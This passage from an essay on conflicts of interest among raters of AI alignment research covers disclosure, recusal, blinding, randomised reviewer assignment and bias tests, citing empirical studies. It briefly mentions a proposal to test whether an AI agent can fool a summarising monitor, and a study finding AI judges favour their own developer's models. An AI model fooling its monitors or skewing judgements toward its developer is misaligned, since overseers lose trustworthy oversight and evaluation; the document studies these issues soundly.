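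Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Each of the 147 student participants was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimate was to its true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators advised by this second group got a note in large type disclosing the adviser's incentive.

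| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

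Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed. They suggested about $7 more than they privately believed, compared with about $3 when the conflict was hidden. Estimators who saw the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because students tended to undervalue the jars, which offset the inflated advice. Individual guesses were further off.

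Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both reasons further.

The result also held in a second experiment in the dissertation, in which 261 people estimated what four houses near the university had sold for. They had much better information than in the coin-jar experiment and the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000.

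Other experiments limit how widely the finding applies. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of whatever norm they think applies. Disclosure tended to increase bias among volunteers playing financial advisers, a role in which people expect self-interest, and to reduce it among volunteers playing doctors. It typically reduced bias among real financial and medical professionals. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that concern for reputation restrained advisers only when their conflict was undisclosed.

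Alignment researchers are professionals with a norm of accuracy, so Sah's result is the more encouraging precedent. But *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A reminder of professional norms may do much less to reduce unintentional bias, which made up most of the bias in the earlier valuation experiments.

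A randomised trial by John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), published in the *BMJ*, tested whether disclosure changes how experts judge research. It covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Only some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest forms before reviewing. Manuscripts scored an average of 2.74 out of 5 with the forms and 2.70 without. Where the authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the forms and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on those manuscripts ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so the forms are very unlikely to have made reviewers much harsher on them.

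The trial suggests that experts who read a disclosure make little use of it, though it doesn't show that the reviewers should have been harsher, since a sponsored study may be sound. Similarly, someone who learns that Hanna holds $500,000 of shares and gave a paper a 4 can't tell from that whether an unbiased score would have been 4, 3.7 or 3.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an experiment Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as what the population of the United States is, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

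Disclosure can make it harder to disagree. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) found that people who hear about an adviser's conflict worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. In a paired discussion like TASTE's, a rater might therefore hesitate to challenge a partner's score when the partner has just mentioned owning shares. The effect was weaker when an outside source made the disclosure, so the organiser should probably disclose raters' conflicts instead of leaving it to the raters.

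Readers may never learn of many ties. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* surveyed two samples of published review reports, covering 330 and 263 reviewers. Only 2% and 4% of reviewers declared a conflict, while 28% and 30% had no statement either way. None of the editors had a statement. The low rates of declared conflicts could mean that journals avoid conflicted reviewers or that reviewers don't report their conflicts.

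A reward model learns from the scores it is given and doesn't discount those from conflicted raters on its own. Disclosing the raters' ties has no effect until engineers use that information to drop or reweight scores. For training, disclosure is therefore useful mainly because the other remedies depend on it.

### Recusal

Recusal removes a conflicted rater's own score, but the person being rated may still benefit from the tie. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. Committee members could not score applicants with whom they had ties, yet those applicants still received competence scores about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than others with similar publication records.

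*Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), by Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten, repeated the analysis on later applications to the Swedish council. The first study had found a bias against women, while this one found a bias in their favour. The advantage of a tie remained, at about 15% of the score, even though the gender gap had reversed. Both studies are observational, so well-connected applicants may simply have been better in ways that publication records miss.

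The remaining members may have been generous out of courtesy to their colleague. They may also have shared the colleague's view of good work, as Teplitskiy and colleagues suggested for reviewers who are close in the co-author network. If courtesy is the cause, an organiser can choose not to tell the panel who stepped aside and why. Shared standards are harder to deal with, because the organiser would have to recruit raters from a different school of thought.

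Recusal works best when only one rater has the bias. Suppose Hanna adds 0.5 points to a paper from her company, and the other three raters, who know and like her, add 0.2 each. The average is 0.275 points too high. If her replacement is another acquaintance who also adds 0.2, the average is still 0.2 points too high, so recusal removes only about a quarter of the error.

In a process like TASTE's, a recused rater also has to stay out of the paired discussions, where he could still change someone else's score.

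### Blinding

Hiding the authors' names addresses a different bias, which can affect even raters with no ties. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, 2017) measured this bias at a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of about 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not.

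Reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely than blinded reviewers to recommend papers from well-known sources. Their odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high as those of blinded reviewers for famous authors, 1.58 times for top universities and 2.10 times for top companies. A top-company paper with a 20% chance of a positive recommendation under blind review would have a 34% chance if reviewers saw the names. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that the statistical test behind these figures can produce false alarms under plausible conditions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

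A rater who respects a leading AI developer might rate its model's work more generously, and one who distrusts AI-written research might rate it more harshly. TASTE's instructions named Claude, so its design did not guard against either bias.

Hiding that an AI wrote a short proposal seems feasible. In an appendix, Baig and colleagues describe an informal blind trial from December 2025. They had an AI system, different from the one they later used for TASTE, generate 40 proposals on controlling untrustworthy models. They picked the best two, reformatted them and entered them in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program, among proposals by human researchers. Nobody noticed that an AI had written either proposal. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

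Two proposals are too few to show how AI work compares with human work or how often people would detect it. Longer texts may also be easier to recognise, as the LMCA team found with its critiques. Baig and colleagues think the result partly reflects how little a reviewer can check in 30 minutes.

Even if blinding hides the source of a paper perfectly, raters can still see its conclusion. "Hierarchical Monitor Attacks", the proposal that came 37th, would test whether an AI agent can fool a monitoring system in which one model summarises another's reasoning. A researcher who had built such a monitor could tell from the title that the work might embarrass them, without knowing who wrote it. Hanna would also recognise her company's monitoring method from its description, so she would know who benefits if it works, with or without the developer's name on the paper.

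To reduce this kind of bias, an organiser would have to hide an experiment's results until raters have read the question and methods and submitted a score for them. Mahoney's referees gave the same methods very different scores depending on the result, so collecting the methods score first should remove much of that difference. Raters could then see the results and score the finding separately. This works for experiments but not for conceptual arguments, whose conclusions are part of what raters have to judge. It may not help much with a proposal if raters can guess the likely result.

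### Limits on who rates which paper

An expert may want to rate papers about their own method of detecting deception, either because they know the subject or because they want to stop a rival. Conferences call it torpedo reviewing when a reviewer seeks out a paper in order to get it rejected. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes assigning papers partly at random, which limits a reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper, whatever their motive.

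Conference software normally gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and stated preferences, and picks the assignment with the highest total. Jecmen and colleagues instead choose a probability *F* for every pair. They maximise

sum over all pairs of *similarity* × *F*

while keeping each *F* below a cap, giving every paper the required number of reviewers and giving no reviewer too many papers. The software then draws an actual assignment at random in a way that respects those probabilities. An organiser can set a lower cap for a pair that looks risky, for example if the reviewer and author have worked together.

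The loss in match quality was modest on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When each reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper was capped at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity between reviewers and papers. Jecmen and colleagues also sorted reviewers at random into groups of 15, standing in for institutions, and barred two members of the same group from reviewing the same paper. This did not reduce total similarity any further.

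Jecmen and colleagues simulated a reviewer who bids for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding but was certain to get it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match had more than a one-in-four chance. With the cap, no reviewer who tried this had more than a 50% chance. The researchers can't say how much manipulation the cap would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are manipulating the process.

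Such caps are harder to meet with small panels. If four raters must judge each paper and no rater may have more than a 50% chance of being assigned it, at least eight raters must be eligible. If three members of a ten-person panel recuse themselves, only seven are eligible, and their average chance of being assigned the paper is 57%, above the cap.

Spreading out conflicted raters also helps some uses of the scores more than others. If four of Hanna's colleagues rate the same paper, they can decide the verdict on it, so a limit of one employee per paper protects that verdict. But suppose a developer collects 400 ratings on 100 favourable papers as training data, and employees supply 100 of them. The average bias in the data is the same whether employees give all four ratings on 25 papers or one rating on each of the 100. Only a limit on the total number of employee ratings would reduce it.

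### A direct test with matched versions

An organiser could also measure whether a tie affects ratings by using the adaptation of Mahoney's experiment suggested earlier, in which raters get versions of a study that differ only in whom the conclusion favours.

Suppose a study compares the developer's monitoring method with a competitor's. The organiser prepares a second version that swaps the two names and leaves everything else the same, including the strength of the evidence, so the developer's method wins in one version and loses in the other. For Piotr, the study could compare his approach to detecting deception with a rival approach. Each rater would see only one version of each study, chosen at random and mixed in with ordinary papers.

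Since honest expectations can also produce a gap between the versions, the organiser compares conflicted raters with people like Ines, who has Piotr's expectations but no stake. The effect of the tie is

(favourable − unfavourable, conflicted raters) − (favourable − unfavourable, unconflicted raters)

If raters with conflicts of interest give the two versions average scores of 3.4 and 2.9, and raters without conflicts give them 3.2 and 3.0, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.2 points, so the estimated effect of the conflict is 0.3 points. The organiser can randomly assign the versions to raters but can't randomly assign who has ties, so raters with ties may also differ from the rest in other ways. Asking all raters beforehand which method they expect to win would help the organiser match raters with ties to similar raters without them.

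The test takes many ratings. To detect a difference *δ* between two groups whose scores have standard deviation *σ*, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

independent ratings. For a 0.3-point difference and a standard deviation of one point, that is about 175 per group. With 50 per group, the test would miss a real difference of this size about two times in three.

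Those 175 ratings would be enough to compare conflicted and unconflicted raters on a single version, or to compare the two versions within one group of raters. Testing whether the gap between conflicted and unconflicted raters differs between the versions would take more ratings, because it combines four averages that each contain noise.

| Design, for an effect of 0.3 points | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
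| Two groups, each rater scores one paper | 175 per group, 350 in total |
| Two groups, each rater scores ten papers, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 | About 330 per group, 660 in total |
| Two gaps compared, independent ratings | About 350 in each of four groups, 1,400 in total |

The second row is larger because a rater's leniency affects all ten of their scores, so ten scores from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If the same people rate both favourable and unfavourable versions of different studies, each person's general leniency cancels out of the gap between their scores for the two versions, but differences in how strongly people lean remain. With 20 studies per rater, comparing the gaps would take about 35 conflicted and 35 unconflicted raters if everyone in a group leaned equally, but 51 of each if the lean varied between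 people with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

TASTE allowed raters about six minutes per proposal, and at that pace 1,400 ratings would take 140 hours. A large developer could afford to pay for that, although rating full papers would take much longer. Finding 70 to 100 qualified raters with the right mix of ties could be harder than paying them.

The organiser should tell raters in advance that some papers have invented results, and identify those papers afterwards. It should also keep these papers out of training data and research archives, where someone could mistake a made-up safety finding for a real one.

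### Measuring a bias and correcting it

If an organiser with ten raters estimates the effect of a tie and subtracts it from the scores, the scores could easily get worse.

Suppose five of the ten raters have a conflict, and all ten rate 54 proposals each, the average in TASTE, half of them favourable. As above, assume that scores vary by one point and leans vary between people by 0.3. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 0.26 points. If the true effect is 0.3, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9. If only ten of each rater's proposals were related to the tie, the standard error would be about 0.44.

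Subtracting an estimate of the bias replaces the bias with the error in the estimate. On average, this reduces the squared error only if the estimate's standard error is smaller than the true bias. A correction with a standard error of 0.26 would help slightly if the true bias were 0.3 and do harm if it were 0.2.

Training could then magnify the mistake. If the organiser subtracts 0.26 points too many from the favourable scores of five raters out of ten, favourable papers score 0.13 points too low on average. In the earlier example of hard training (*t* = 0.1), this would cut the share of favourable papers from 50% to 21%.

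Raters who know about the correction may also raise their scores to offset it. If Hanna expects to lose 0.3 points from every favourable score, she can add 0.3, much as the advisers in the coin experiment may have done. Conflicted raters may also score a method higher because they know more about it, and subtracting the difference would then remove useful information from the scores.

An organiser could normally check which group was right by waiting for later evidence, but alignment research offers little of it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. This was a small pilot sample classified by one person, but it gives no reason to expect that correct answers will be easy to obtain.

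It is safer to report how much the results depend on conflicted raters. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) did this for AI judges that might favour models from their own developer. Four models answered 50 medical queries with half of the last message missing, so a safe answer would admit uncertainty or ask for more information. Models from the same four developers then judged all 200 answers.

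A judge that gives its own developer's model a high score may be lenient with every model. Afrasyab therefore fitted a statistical model that separated any same-developer advantage from each judge's leniency and each answering model's performance, and the advantage remained. To test whether it could be due to chance, Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and obtained a *p*-value of 0.04, about the lowest possible with 24 pairings. For GPT-5.5, the advantage was about 10 percentage points. Removing the judge from each model's own developer changed which model appeared safest.

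Afrasyab presents the results without those judges as a check rather than a corrected ranking, because a different set of three judges then scores each model, and some are stricter than others. Recusal can cause the same problem on panels of human raters. If it leaves Piotr's papers with lenient raters and his rivals' papers with strict ones, removing the conflicted scores can create a new bias.

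Afrasyab also compared the judges with two clinicians who had no ties to the developers and did not know which model had written each answer. The clinicians accepted 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 answers. This gap is wider than the estimated same-developer advantage, so differences between raters without conflicts can easily hide the effect of a tie to a developer. Afrasyab served as a third rater because no other outside clinician was available, disclosed the conflict, and reported the independent clinicians' scores separately.

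### What exclusion costs

The NIH reviewers Li studied were both biased towards applications related to their own work and better informed about them. Excluding such reviewers also removes their knowledge, and how much that matters depends on how the organiser will use the scores.

A hypothetical panel has three specialists and three generalists. The specialists add half a point to favourable papers, and their scores otherwise vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The generalists have no bias, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The table gives the expected squared error of the panel's average score.

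| Favourable papers scored | All six raters | The three generalists only |
|---|---|---|
| One paper | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| The average of 100 papers | 0.064 | 0.005 |

For a single paper, the full panel is more accurate despite its bias. Excluding the specialists would improve accuracy only if they added more than about 1.1 points. Over 100 papers, most of the noise averages out, so excluding them improves accuracy once the bias exceeds about 0.11 points.

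Reward models learn from many papers, so a developer should be stricter about conflicts when collecting training data than when seeking advice on one project. The developer can also recover some of the lost precision by having the generalists rate more papers. The noise variance of the generalists' average is about three times that of the full panel's, so they would have to rate about three times as many papers to give the same information about quality.

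The generalists may share a blind spot, like the outsiders in the earlier example. Specialists could correct it in written comments before the scoring. The organiser would need to treat these comments with care, since they may be one-sided even when every statement in them is true.

### Remedies for Hanna, Piotr and Leila

The most suitable remedy for Hanna is to bar her from scoring any paper that affects her employer's safety claims, since blinding would not hide the method from her. If a developer has to use employees as raters because outsiders lack access, it should limit both their share of all ratings and the number of them who rate each paper.

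Piotr is harder to replace, and excluding everyone with a research agenda would remove much of the field's expertise. He could score an experiment's methods before seeing its results. The organiser could also cap his chance of getting any one paper, so that he doesn't judge everything written about his approach, and pair him with raters who work on other approaches. Baig and colleagues recommend matching raters more closely to their narrow areas of expertise, to reduce disagreements about how well techniques will generalise. That would probably produce better-informed scores, but it would also send more papers to people with a stake in them, so it needs these safeguards. Matched versions would be especially useful for Piotr's tie to his approach, because they can help separate his stake in it from his honest expectations.

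Leila's risk comes largely from the foundation seeing her scores before it decides on her next grant. The organiser can withhold her name from the foundation or release the scores only after the decision. Pooled payment, one part of the Gujarat reform, would help if an interested party paid the rating fee, but it would not change who funds her non-profit. If she favours the foundation's approach out of loyalty, anonymity won't help, and she should not score papers on that approach.

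Publishing Leila's ties makes it harder to protect her identity, since in a small field a funder could recognise her from a short description. An independent administrator could hold the full record and publish only totals for each kind of tie. If only one or two raters have a given kind of tie, even the total could identify them, so the administrator might have to combine categories.
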